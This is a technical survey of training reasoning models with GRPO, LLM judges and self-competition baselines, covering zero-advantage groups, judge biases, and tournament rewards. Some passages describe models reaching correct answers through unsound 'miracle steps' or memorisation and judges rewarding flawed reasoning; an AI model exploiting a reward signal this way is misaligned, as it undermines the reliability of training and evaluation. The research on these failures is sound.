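# Judge-defined rewards and self-competition baselines in training reasoning models

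## Training by reinforcement and the role of a judge

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. Developers usually train such models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each final answer, and an update makes the successful attempts more likely. Judge-defined rewards and self-competition baselines change where the reward comes from. A judge is a language model, sometimes a copy of the one in training, that reads the attempts and gives verdicts that serve as the reward. Self-competition means rewarding a model for beating its own earlier performance. Both methods can provide a training signal when checking the final answer does not.

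### One training step

The model being trained is the *policy*. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to each possible output and samples one, a token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The steps it writes before or with the answer are its *reasoning trace*, or trace. A *reward* is a number that scores an output. In mathematics and programming, it usually comes from an *answer checker*, a rule or program, such as an exact match or a unit test, that returns 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that such checkers avoid the cost and noise of human grading but need problems with known answers and mostly give no feedback on the intermediate steps.

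Training compares each reward with a *baseline*, a reference level of performance, because the raw reward does not show whether an output is better than what the policy usually produces. For example, a correct answer deserves more reinforcement on a problem that the policy solves one time in ten than on one that it always solves. The difference between the reward and the baseline is the output's *advantage*. The update raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

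An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network to predict the baseline, and that network is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, dropped it. Its method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a *group* of N outputs for the same prompt and uses the group's own average reward as the baseline. For an output with reward $r_i$ the advantage is

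$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their mean. When the reward arrives only at the end, every token in the output gets the same advantage, so a trace with one good idea and ten muddled lines goes up or down as a block.

Suppose four traces earn the rewards 1, 1, 0, 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. A correct trace gets a larger advantage when successes are rarer. With rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct trace gets +1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each.

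Now suppose that all four traces are correct: 1, 1, 1, 1. Every difference from the mean is zero, the standard deviation is zero, and the formula reads 0/0. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the usual convention and sets the advantages to zero. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Arena*, add a small constant to the denominator, which comes to the same thing. Four wrong answers give the same result. This is a *zero-advantage group*, and its rewards teach the policy nothing. (GRPO as DeepSeek published it also penalises the policy for straying from a reference model, and that penalty can still shift the policy a little. It has nothing to do with how good the traces were.)

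### Groups that teach nothing

If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of N traces is uniform (all correct or all incorrect) with probability $p^N + (1-p)^N$. In groups of eight, this is under 1% for a problem solved half the time and about 66% for one solved 95% of the time. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems, using solve rates measured from 64 attempts per problem by Llama-3.1-8B. They found that 59% of groups of four would be uniform, and 44% of groups of eight. By this estimate, larger groups would not bring the share below 11.2%, because the model solved that fraction of the problems either always or never. These figures are for a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, whereas solve rates shift during training as the policy changes.

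Early in training, most of the waste comes from groups in which every answer is wrong. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports an extreme case from experiments with a model of about a billion parameters on grade-school mathematics. Under a prompt without worked examples, the model answered correctly 0.08% of the time, so 99.4% of groups of eight would be entirely wrong. A different prompt raised the success rate to 18.3%, at which 80% of groups carried a signal. Much of the trouble came from the model producing the required answer tags with no sensible answer between them, rather than from mathematical errors.

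Later in training, the balance shifts toward all-correct groups. Zhou and colleagues tracked both kinds of group while training an 8-billion-parameter model from Mistral, and found that all-wrong groups dominated at the start and all-correct groups became more common as the policy improved. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, showed the same steady rise in problems that the policy solves every time. A checker therefore provides less training signal on a given set of problems as the policy gets better at them.

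DAPO's remedy is to sample more prompts than the update needs and discard the uniform groups. Adding this step to an otherwise complete system raised the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42 to 50. It is less clear whether discarding traces wastes much computation. DAPO argues that the extra sampling need not slow training, because the longest traces dominate generation time anyway, at least when the whole system waits for a batch to finish. Zhou and colleagues use a system that does not wait in this way, and there the extra sampling clearly added work. Their checker-only run generated about 908 traces per update, compared with roughly 460 in runs that made use of uniform groups.

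### Right answers from bad reasoning

An answer checker also does not assess how the policy reached its answer. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined solutions with correct final answers from a small model trained on final answers alone, and sorted those with unsound reasoning into six types. One is numerical coincidence, as when a solver simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes. Another is inferring a general rule from a few tested cases. The "miracle steps" of the title are jumps to the correct result from a derivation that was not leading to it. When the researchers made the model answer without reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 83% of the miracle-step problems, against 63% for the other types. This fits the suspicion that the model had memorised some of the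 answers.

Larger models also used faulty reasoning. On 32 problems chosen because the small model only ever solved them unsoundly, the researchers found faulty reasoning in 4 of 29 solutions from GPT-5-thinking and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. These rates are for 2025 models on a deliberately difficult set and don't estimate how often faulty reasoning occurs in general.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether rewarding a model for correct answers makes it depend more on its own reasoning. They cut reasoning traces short at successive points, forced an answer, and measured how much the prediction changed. They also tested whether another model could recover the answer from the trace without seeing the question. Across 40 puzzle-like tasks, training a 3-billion-parameter model reduced its dependence on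 the trace on 19 tasks and made the answer less recoverable on 17. Both measures reliably improved only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. The model could learn many of the other tasks without written reasoning, which probably explains much of the result.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove that if sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does, then in large groups with mixed rewards, sound traces get a positive advantage on average and unsound ones a negative advantage. For example, if half of a policy's traces are sound, and sound traces are correct 90% of the time and unsound ones 30%, the average advantages are about +0.61 and −0.61. They also had a model grade the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter policy before and after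 training, and found that sound traces had become more common.

But the theorem is about averages, so an unsound trace in the same example that happens to reach the right answer still gets an advantage of +0.82, and the update reinforces it. The effect also depends on the gap between the success rates of sound and unsound traces. If memorised answers raise the unsound traces' success rate from 30% to 80%, the average advantage of sound reasoning drops from 0.61 to about 0.14. The proof also assumes a group with mixed rewards, so it doesn't apply once the policy gets every answer right, when only differences in reasoning are left to learn from.

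### What a judge adds

A judge can rank traces that the checker scores alike. If the checker marks four solutions correct, the judge can rank a rigorous one above one with a gap in its reasoning, so their rewards differ. GRPO accepts any number as a reward, so the rest of the update can stay the same.

Zhou and colleagues print two verdicts from their judge, which had the correct answer in its prompt. In the first, both traces correctly count nine functions with a given range, and the judge chose the one that also explained why the domain could contain no further points. The second verdict concerns a quiz problem whose answer is 27. One trace gave 41 with hardly any argument. The other looked at small cases, inferred that n questions allow 2n different scores, and answered 20. The judge picked 20 because it was closer to 27 and showed some reasoning. But the inferred pattern holds only for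 one, two and three questions and fails at four, where nine scores are possible. The attempt may well be the better of the two, but the judge rewarded generalising from a handful of cases, one of the habits on Mang and colleagues' list. A judge can provide a training signal where the checker cannot, but it is much less reliable.

A *pointwise* judge scores one output alone, say 0, 0.5 or 1, while a *pairwise* judge chooses the better of two outputs for the same prompt. Pointwise judging needs only one call per trace, and its scores have meaning outside the group. However, the scores are hard to keep consistent from one trace to the next, and a coarse scale can give all four correct traces a 1, which leaves the group with zero advantage again. A pairwise judge only has to choose the better of two traces, but comparing every possible pair of eight traces takes 28 calls. Its verdicts are also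 purely relative, so the best of eight bad traces still wins, and they can shift with the order in which the judge receives the traces.

When Zhou and colleagues used each kind of judge only on uniform groups, the pairwise version averaged 53.5 across six benchmarks and the pointwise version 51.3. This is some evidence that comparing solutions works better than scoring them individually, but the pointwise judge used only three grades, and any completely correct solution received the top one. A finer scale might have narrowed the gap.

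### From human labels to judges of reasoning

Models' judgments were used as rewards before reasoning models existed. Around 2022, the standard way to shape a chatbot was reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compared pairs of responses, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and the policy was trained on the reward model's scores. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced part of the human labelling. A language model was given a written principle and two responses to a harmful prompt, and chose the better response. A preference model trained on those choices supplied the reward. Anthropic used AI labels only for harmlessness and kept human labels for helpfulness. Others soon used AI feedback for summarisation, according to *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024).

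In these systems the judge and the policy were separate. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used one model for both. The model, built on Llama 2 70B, wrote four responses to each prompt and scored each from 0 to 5. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a training pair for the next version. Over three iterations, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the evaluator, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, but its mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve. The scoring prompt covered relevance, usefulness and clarity, which are of little help in finding a wrong step in a proof.

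Researchers in 2025 tried to fix that weakness. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) had the model judge individual steps of a mathematical solution instead of whole responses. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds and Lopez (2025) trained models on number puzzles and integrals, using the models' own verdicts as the reward. The models judged without reference solutions, so each was a *reference-free judge*. The method relies on answers being easier to check than to find, which is true of integrals but not of every kind of problem. Mang and colleagues had their judge score the whole trace using a rubric for each problem, which cut miracle steps by 71% compared with training on answers alone.

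Pairwise tournaments had already spread to open-ended tasks such as writing and image generation, which have no answer checker. *Reasoning Arena* applied them to mathematics in 2026, but still used the checker's rewards whenever those differed within a group.

### The loop, and an earlier self as opponent

In one round of such training, the policy writes a group of traces for a prompt. The judge scores or compares them, and a rule turns its verdicts, alone or combined with the checker's result, into one reward per trace. The update raises the probability of traces whose reward is above the baseline and lowers the probability of the rest, and the updated policy writes the next group. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) classes a repeating loop of this kind as self-improvement if it runs without continuing human annotation, even when outside models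 do the judging.

Rewards within a group depend only on how its traces compare with one another, so they stay the same if every trace improves by the same amount. Self-competition measures progress by comparing the current policy with a *snapshot*, a frozen copy of the policy from earlier in training. Both answer the same prompts, and the judge compares their traces. The current policy's *win rate* is the share of these comparisons that its traces win. A policy that wins 60 of 100 comparisons has improved on the snapshot, according to the judge.

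## How a judge compares two reasoning traces

A win rate is an average over many comparisons. In each one, a judge reads a question and two reasoning traces, writes a short assessment and picks a winner. The judge makes several kinds of measurable error, and some are largest when the two traces are close in quality, as two attempts by the same model at the same problem often are.

### From prompt to verdict

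*Teach-to-Reason* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used pairwise comparisons to train models that answer exam questions about chest X-rays. The judge, a 4-billion-parameter text model from Alibaba's Qwen family, is not given the X-ray. Its prompt contains the radiologist's report, the exam question, the official answer and two traces, randomly labelled A and B.

The prompt then lists the criteria for a good trace. The trace should be correct, meaning that it agrees with the report and makes no medical errors, and internally consistent, with each step following from the one before. It should support the official answer by building on findings visible in the image, instead of restating the answer or drifting toward a different one. It should also be relevant, clear and free of invented findings. The prompt repeats the instruction to ignore length several times.

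The judge writes a brief justification and then a single letter, A or B. This order matters because a language model produces text from left to right, so the justification can influence the letter only if it comes first. The judge is not allowed to declare a tie. A program discards malformed replies and matches the letter to the trace it stood for.

Zhou and colleagues used a far shorter prompt for mathematics. They asked the judge to compare the final answers and the quality of the reasoning, allowed a tie, and capped the analysis at 500 words to leave room for the verdict.

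Both of these judges see the correct answer, which makes their task much easier. A reference-free judge has to work out which answer is right, and on a problem it cannot solve it may pick the more fluent mistake. With the answer in the prompt, a judge can spot a wrong result mostly by matching. But it may then reward a wrong answer for being numerically close, as happened with the quiz problem. Seeing the answer also makes it hard for the judge to tell real reasoning from an argument built backwards from the answer. That risk is acute in *Teach-to-Reason*, because the model that writes the comparison traces also sees the answer and the report. The judge is therefore asked whether a trace sounds as if it came from reading the film, but it can only check how the text sounds. When both traces reach the correct answer, seeing that answer doesn't help the judge choose between them.

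### From verdict to number

The simplest conversion gives a trace 1 for a win, 1/2 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Zhou and colleagues use a softened version. If $o_{XY}$ is the score of trace X against trace Y, then

$$o_{XY} = \begin{cases} g & \text{if X wins} \\ 1/2 & \text{if they tie} \\ 1-g & \text{if Y wins} \end{cases}$$

with g above 1/2 and at most 1. At g = 1 this is the simple rule. At g = 0.9 a win counts as 0.9 and a loss as 0.1, so one verdict, which may be mistaken, counts as weaker evidence. Softening makes no difference if the reward is a plain win rate, because it shrinks all the differences within a group by the same factor and GRPO's division by the standard deviation stretches them back. It matters when a program uses the verdicts to estimate an underlying strength for each trace.

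Under either rule, the two scores from a comparison must sum to 1:

$$o_{XY} + o_{YX} = 1$$

Two traces cannot each be better than the other, so whatever one gains the other loses, and their scores sum to 1. In a tie the scores are equal, so each trace gets 1/2. If a tie were worth 0.7 instead, a trace that tied every comparison would average 0.7 and outrank one that won 60% of its comparisons and lost the rest.

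A real judge can break the rule that the two traces' scores against each other sum to 1. For example, a judge that always picks the first trace it is shown will choose X when X comes first and Y when Y comes first. Each trace then scores 1 against the other, so the sum is 2.

### Position bias

Few judges are that extreme, but many favor one slot. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a collection of chat responses with expert human preferences, and showed every pair in both orders. An unbiased judge would choose slot A half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate differed from half by 0.2 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.6's by 0.4, GPT-5.4's by 8.3 and Qwen 3 8B's by 19.2. Asking the same question again does not expose this bias, because a biased judge can give the same answer each time. The two most biased judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini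 2.5 Flash, were also among the most consistent across repeats.

A judge's position bias on one task is a poor guide to its bias on another, and even the position it favours can change. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the first response on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which compared summaries, the same model favoured the second summary in 273 order-dependent verdicts and the first in 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second in 794 such verdicts and the first in one, although its bias in Norman and colleagues' audit was only 4.1 points.

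A judge is most likely to change its verdict when the order of two texts is swapped if the texts are close in quality. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) used school reading passages that teachers had compared for difficulty. GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders on 96% of pairs in the quarter the teachers had placed farthest apart, but on only 66% in the closest quarter. Brocai and Becker argue that these flips do little harm when the aim is to rank a whole collection, since swapping near-equal items barely changes the ranking. For example, Gemma 3 4B contradicted itself on 78% of pairs, yet its final ranking matched the teachers' about as well as that of the far more consistent GPT-5.4-nano.

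That reassurance carries over poorly to training. The traces in an all-correct group come from one policy and reach the same answer, so many pairs are probably close in quality. GRPO rescales the differences the judge reports to a standard size. If the verdicts on a group of near-equal traces are mostly noise, the resulting advantages are still as large as those in a group with real differences.

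There are three common remedies. They do different things:

- **Random order** costs nothing, and both *Teach-to-Reason* and *Reasoning Arena* use it. Over many comparisons, each trace sits in the favoured slot about as often as in the other. Individual verdicts are still wrong, but the errors no longer point in one direction.
- **Judging both orders** doubles the number of calls. The program averages the two results, so a trace that wins both times gets 1 and a verdict that flips becomes a tie. The judge that always picks the first slot would rate every pair as equal, which is a fair summary of what it knows.
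- **Mirroring** means recording each result twice, as $o$ for X against Y and as $1-o$ for Y against X. This guarantees that the scores sum to 1 without a second call. It cannot correct a biased verdict, however. If X won only because it came first, the mirrored record just shows Y losing. Zhou and colleagues combine mirroring with random order for this reason.

### Length, style and cycles

Length bias, a preference for the longer response whatever its content, was a marked problem in 2023 but now looks small. Norman and colleagues' audit, which used a single judging prompt, found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 judges. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) derived 149,290 comparisons from judges' rankings, and the longer response won 53.7% of them. Neither figure controls for quality, so some of the longer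 responses may have deserved to win. Both studies also used texts from models that were not being trained on the judge's verdicts, and training can reinforce even a slight preference thousands of times.

Judges may also prefer text in their own style. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) lists this self-preference among the documented failures of judges, but Norman and colleagues' audit did not test for it, and how much it affects comparisons of reasoning traces is uncertain. When all the traces in a group come from one policy, a general liking for that policy's style lifts them all equally and cancels out, but a bias remains if some traces resemble the judge's own writing more than others. Zhou and colleagues' main judge comes from DeepSeek and their policy from Mistral, which gives some protection. In *Teach-to-Reason*, the judge and the models it compares are all from the Qwen family.

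A judge's verdicts can also contradict each other even when each looks reasonable alone. For example, a judge may prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, which forms a cycle. *TrustJudge* (2025) measures such contradictions as the share of subsets of a given size that contain one. Eight traces, for example, have 56 subsets of three. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found cycles at rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. *Can LLMs Rank?* reports that inconsistent preferences are more common among weaker judges and between items of similar quality.

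Brocai and Becker, by contrast, found essentially no strict cycles for any of six judges on two collections of texts. A judge that decided every pair by coin toss would produce strict cycles in a quarter of triples. Their result probably differs because they had each pair judged in both orders and counted a verdict that flipped as a tie, which removes most of the weak verdicts that cycles depend on. The remaining inconsistencies were triples in which X tied with Y and Y tied with Z, but X beat Z. These made up 3.6% to 29.3% of triples and need not be errors, since two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

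When a judge's preferences form a cycle, the reward loses the information in those comparisons. If trace A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each trace has a win rate of 1/2, so all three get zero advantage.

### Training a judge to reason first

A judge can give consistent verdicts that are wrong about the reasoning. JudgeBench tests for this with 350 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect response to a hard question. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the correct label about 96% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B about 66%. Yet Llama ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, so skill at judging chat is weak evidence of skill at judging reasoning.

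Using the best models as judges throughout training is expensive. Even the tournament with the fewest judge calls in Zhou and colleagues' work averaged 7.7 per group, which comes to roughly 700,000 calls in a run of 1,500 updates with 60 groups each. Several teams have therefore trained smaller judges, separately from any policy, with the same kind of reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models. The judge receives a pair whose better member is known, writes out its reasoning, and is rewarded if its verdict is right. Because the reward depends only on the verdict, this training has the same weakness as rewarding a reasoning model only for its final answer. A judge that guesses is rewarded half the time, however bad its reasons.

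In *J1*, a project at Meta, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) built 22,000 pairs of better and worse responses to train judges, without human labels. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse response was a model's attempt that reached the wrong answer. For 17,000 everyday prompts, a model altered the instruction and answered the altered version, which gave a fluent response to the wrong request. The judges learned to set out criteria, write their own reference answer and recheck each response before deciding.

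Training reduced position bias but did not eliminate it. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model that J1 started from changed its verdict when the two responses swapped places on 44% of pairs in PPE Correctness, a benchmark that tests judges on problems with checkable answers. Training on both orders of each pair cut this to 37%, and rewarding the judge only when it was right in both orders cut it to 29%.

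Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, from Salesforce, changed the training rule itself. They had found that judges contradict themselves more as tasks get harder, and especially on reasoning. For each pair, the judge in training writes 32 judgments, 16 in each order, and the advantage of a judgment with reward R has two parts:

$$A = \frac{R - \text{mean}_{\text{all}}}{\text{std}_{\text{all}}} + \frac{R - \text{mean}_{\text{order}}}{\text{std}_{\text{order}}}$$

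The first part compares a judgment's reward with the rewards of all 32 judgments, and the second compares it with those of the 16 in the same order. Suppose the judge always picks slot A. It is right in the 16 judgments where the better response comes first and wrong in the other 16. If each order were its own group, all the rewards within a group would be equal and the judge would learn nothing. Across all 32, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so right verdicts get +1 and wrong ones −1, and the update discourages choosing A when B is better. Both parts seem necessary, since training with the first alone did not improve accuracy.

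With about 10,000 pairs, this method raised a 7-billion-parameter judge's consistency between orders on JudgeBench from 69% to 81%. Ordinary GRPO on a balanced version of the same data reached 73%. Training the judge to imitate a larger model's written judgments made it less accurate than it was before training. But specialising lowered accuracy on a test of helpful and harmless chat from 83% to 78%.

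Some checks, such as counting letters, are hard to do in prose. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes TIR-Judge, a judge trained at Google and Emory University to write and run short programs while it evaluates responses. In one test, the prompt asked for a letter written all in capitals that used the letter O at least 40 times. TIR-Judge's code counted 58 Os in the first response and 60 in the second, and found that the second was not all in capitals. The untrained Qwen model counted 23 and 20, then contradicted its own count by choosing the response with 20 for having more.

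TIR-Judge trained on about 26,000 pairs and did not see reference answers. A correct verdict earned the full reward only if the output format was right and any code ran without errors. Otherwise, it earned a tenth of the reward. The training was essential, since giving the untrained 8-billion-parameter model the same tool raised its accuracy on PPE Correctness only from 65.5% to 65.7%.

| Judge | Benchmark and measure | Guessing | Before | After |
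|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1, 8B | JudgeBench, right in both orders | 25% | 32.3% | 42.0% |
| J1, 70B | JudgeBench, right in both orders | 25% | 48.6% | 60.0% |
| J4R, 7B | JudgeBench, right in both orders | 25% | 49.1% | 56.9% |
| TIR-Judge, 8B | PPE Correctness, accuracy | 50% | 65.5% | 75.7% |

These gains are substantial, but the small judges in the table still make many mistakes. In the J4R comparison, OpenAI's o1, with no special training as a judge, was right in both orders on 84% of JudgeBench pairs.

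Judging responses in pairs is not always better than scoring them separately. Whitehouse and colleagues trained a pointwise judge on the same data, rewarding it when it gave the better response the higher score. It scored each response alone, from 0 to 10, so the order of the responses could not affect it. At 8 billion parameters, it ranked 53.8% of PPE Correctness pairs correctly, compared with 43.9% for the best pairwise version. But the pairwise judge had to be right in both orders, which penalizes a judge whose choice changes with the order. TIR-Judge did better with pairs than with single scores, at 75.7% against 70.3%.

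### Learning which criterion matters

A reward for the right verdict does not show the judge which of its reasons were relevant. This matters little in mathematics, where correctness usually decides the verdict, but more in tasks where the judge must weigh several criteria. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used the one- or two-sentence explanations that human annotators wrote for their preferences. The model first writes a judgment without seeing the explanation. A second copy, which does see it, then predicts each next word of that judgment, and training moves the first copy's predictions toward the second's. The judge therefore gets guidance at every word instead of one reward at the end.

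"Position" in the title means a place in the judge's own text, not slot A or B. The explanation makes the second copy more certain of what comes next at some positions and less certain at others. When an annotator remarked that a response was "difficult to read", the copy became almost certain that the next criterion would be readability. In one story-writing task, the model had settled on originality, but the annotator's concern with verifiable facts made correctness and fidelity plausible choices again. Hong and colleagues suspected that positions where certainty rises teach the judge to memorise particular phrases, so they dropped the 70% of positions where it rose most and trained on the rest.

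With a 30-billion-parameter model, the method averaged 82.5% accuracy across two benchmarks, compared with 80.3% for reinforcement on verdicts and 80.2% for the same method with every position included. Dropping positions at random gave 79.6%, so the gain did not come merely from training on less text. The method improved most over reinforcement in subjective categories, such as chat (74.1% to 80.5%) and factuality (71.8% to 79.2%). On mathematics, reinforcement matched the method on one benchmark and beat it on the other, 87.4% to 84.2%.

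Each judge also picked the best of eight pieces of creative writing in a knockout tournament. The new judge's picks beat reference responses 63.2% of the time, compared with 55.6% for the picks of the judge trained by reinforcement. This test is closer than a benchmark to the judge's job in training, but no policy was learning from the verdicts. For reasoning traces, the method seems most relevant when every answer in a group is correct and the judge has to decide how much weight to give rigour, completeness and clarity.

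### When the traces do not fit

A judge can compare two complete traces only if both fit in its context window. Zhou and colleagues' policy could write up to 81,920 tokens per attempt, and they note that a pair of complete traces can exceed 160,000. Their judge's window held 32,768 tokens, including the problem, the reference answer and the judge's own analysis. Longer inputs would also have slowed training, so the judge compared only the concise reasoning in the policy's final responses, not the longer working that preceded it. Han and colleagues avoided the problem because their comparison traces were at most 4,096 tokens long, and two of those fit easily in a 32,768-token window.

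A judge that reads only the final write-up cannot tell a sound derivation from a lucky guess written up neatly. Training on its verdict still reinforces or discourages the whole output, including the reasoning the judge did not read.

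## Turning verdicts into rewards

A pairwise judge returns one verdict for each pair of traces, but GRPO needs one reward for each trace. The most direct conversion is a full round robin. The judge compares every trace in a group with every other, and a trace's reward is its win rate against the rest of the group:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} o_{ij}$$

As before, $o_{ij}$ is trace i's score against trace j. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) applies this reward to image generators, and Zhou and colleagues used it in one version of their mathematics training.

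### Win rates within a group

Suppose a group has four traces. A beats B, C and D, and the other three beat each other in a cycle (B beats C, C beats D, and D beats B). A wins all three of its comparisons and the others win one of three each, so A's win rate is 1 and the others tie at 1/3. Subtracting the mean of 1/2 leaves +1/2 for A and −1/6 for each of the others, which GRPO rescales to the same advantages as for one correct answer in four.

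The mean is 1/2 in every group, not just this one. The two scores in a comparison sum to 1, so each comparison is worth one point in total. A round robin has N(N−1)/2 comparisons and therefore N(N−1)/2 points. Each trace's points are divided by N−1, and the average over N traces is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \cdot \frac{N(N-1)}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The average win rate within a group is always 1/2, even with ties or softened wins. A group of eight excellent proofs has the same average as a group of eight hopeless ones, so win rates rank the traces in a group but cannot show whether the whole group has improved. A developer using an answer checker can watch the average reward climb during training, whereas the average win rate stays flat.

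In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write research reports with a reward that also came from comparisons within the group. They used the reward curve only to check that the computation was working, and measured progress on a separate benchmark. Opponents from outside the group, such as an earlier version of the policy, would remove the constraint.

The judge can instead score each output alone, but this has its own problem when the outputs in a group are similar in quality. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, trained agents to plan trips and found that individual scores bunched together as the policy improved, for instance between 0.8 and 0.9 on a scale of 0 to 1. When the judge scored the same plan repeatedly, its scores varied about as much as the scores of different plans did. GRPO then scaled up these noisy differences into full-sized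 advantages. *Pref-GRPO* reports the same problem in image generation, where one scoring model also pushed the policy toward over-saturated pictures.

Win rates only partly solve this, because GRPO scales them up in the same way. If a judge decided every verdict in a group of eight by coin toss, the win rates would typically have a standard deviation of about 0.19, compared with 0.33 for a judge with perfectly consistent preferences. The case for win rates therefore depends on the judge being better at comparing outputs than at scoring them.

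### Knockouts

A round robin takes 28 comparisons for a group of eight, 120 for sixteen and 496 for thirty-two. This growth is a problem because larger groups can improve the trained model. On Open-Travel, a set of 250 trip-planning requests, Zhang and colleagues raised their model's score from 32.5% to 41.8% by increasing the group size from eight to sixteen. The score is the share of decided comparisons in which two evaluators, Qwen3-Max and Claude Sonnet 4, preferred the model's work to that of a strong commercial model.

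One option is to compare each response with a single reference. *Writing-Zero* (2025), a method for creative writing, picks the reference at random and gives each response a positive or negative advantage depending on the verdict. This needs only about one comparison per response, but it sorts the group into just two grades.

A knockout bracket gives a finer order. It takes seven comparisons to pick a winner from eight traces, but the places below first are unreliable. If the draw pairs the two best traces in the first round, the second-best is eliminated in the same round as the weakest.

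Zhang and colleagues reduce this risk by seeding the bracket. The policy generates one trace by always choosing the most probable next token, and the judge compares each of the other traces with it. The results give a provisional order. The bracket then pairs the top seed with the bottom seed, the second with the second from bottom, and so on. A trace's final rank depends on how far it gets, and average scores separate traces that go out in the same round. The reward falls in equal steps from 1 for first place to 0 for last. For a group of N traces, seeding and the bracket each take N−1 comparisons, so a group of eight needs 14 in total.

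With Qwen3-Max as the training judge, the seeded bracket reached 32.5% on Open-Travel, almost the same as the 32.9% from a full round robin. Double elimination, which drops a trace after two losses, reached 30.2% with the same number of comparisons but no seeding. The seeding comparisons alone gave 27.8%. The model scored 16.4% before this training.

The seeded bracket even beat the round robin on two of the five kinds of request. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to seeding, which they say filters out noise. But each kind has only 50 test requests, and the larger of the two leads was 3.6 points, or about two requests.

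The bracket also saves fewer judge calls than it appears to. Zhang and colleagues judge every pair in both orders to counter position bias, so 14 comparisons take 28 calls. A round robin that judges each pair once, in random order, also takes 28 calls. At this group size, the bracket saves calls only if the round robin also uses both orders.

### Repeated tournaments

Yang and colleagues deal with unlucky draws by running the knockout several times, shuffling the eight outputs before each run. Each output gets a point for every win. The total points, rescaled so that the best output gets 1 and the worst 0, become the reward. Each run takes seven judge calls, so three runs take 21 and four take 28.

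One logged example shows why a single bracket is risky. The policy wrote eight drafts of a research methodology on sanitation in South African housing, and the drafts competed in two brackets. A bracket's champion earns three points, and no draft totaled more than three, so each bracket's champion must have lost its first match in the other bracket. A judge with consistent preferences would have picked the same champion both times, whatever the draw.

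More repeats should average out such accidents, but results on Deep Research Bench, a set of 100 research tasks, are erratic. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, and Qwen2.5-72B was both the training judge and the evaluator.

| Reward | Calls per prompt | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin | 28 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| One bracket | 7 | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| Two brackets | 14 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
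| Three brackets | 21 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Four brackets | 28 | 46.3 | 55.0 |

Using three tournament brackets produced the best model after one pass through the data and the worst after two. Yang and colleagues suggest that different designs suit different stages of training. Each figure comes from a single training run, so chance differences between runs seem at least as likely an explanation.

There is better evidence that tournaments in general compare well with the round robin. Yang and colleagues also tried a variant in which the judge picks two winners from each group of four. They used a different model, Qwen3-30B, to evaluate the models this variant produced after one epoch. Every version, from one repeat to four, scored between 38.6 and 43.1, while the round robin scored 35.5.

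### Reusing earlier judgments

The schemes described so far discard every comparison after the update, but *RankBuffer* (2026) keeps some of the results. For each prompt, it stores a short list of complete responses ranked from worst to best. The list starts with four responses from Nectar, a public dataset with seven ranked answers per prompt, and later includes the policy's own outputs.

To rank a new group, the judge places each response in the stored list, using a separate call for each one. These calls can run in parallel. If several responses fall in the same gap in the list, the judge ranks them against each other in one more call. Joining the gaps in order gives a complete ranking of the group, which is converted into evenly spaced rewards from −1 to 1.

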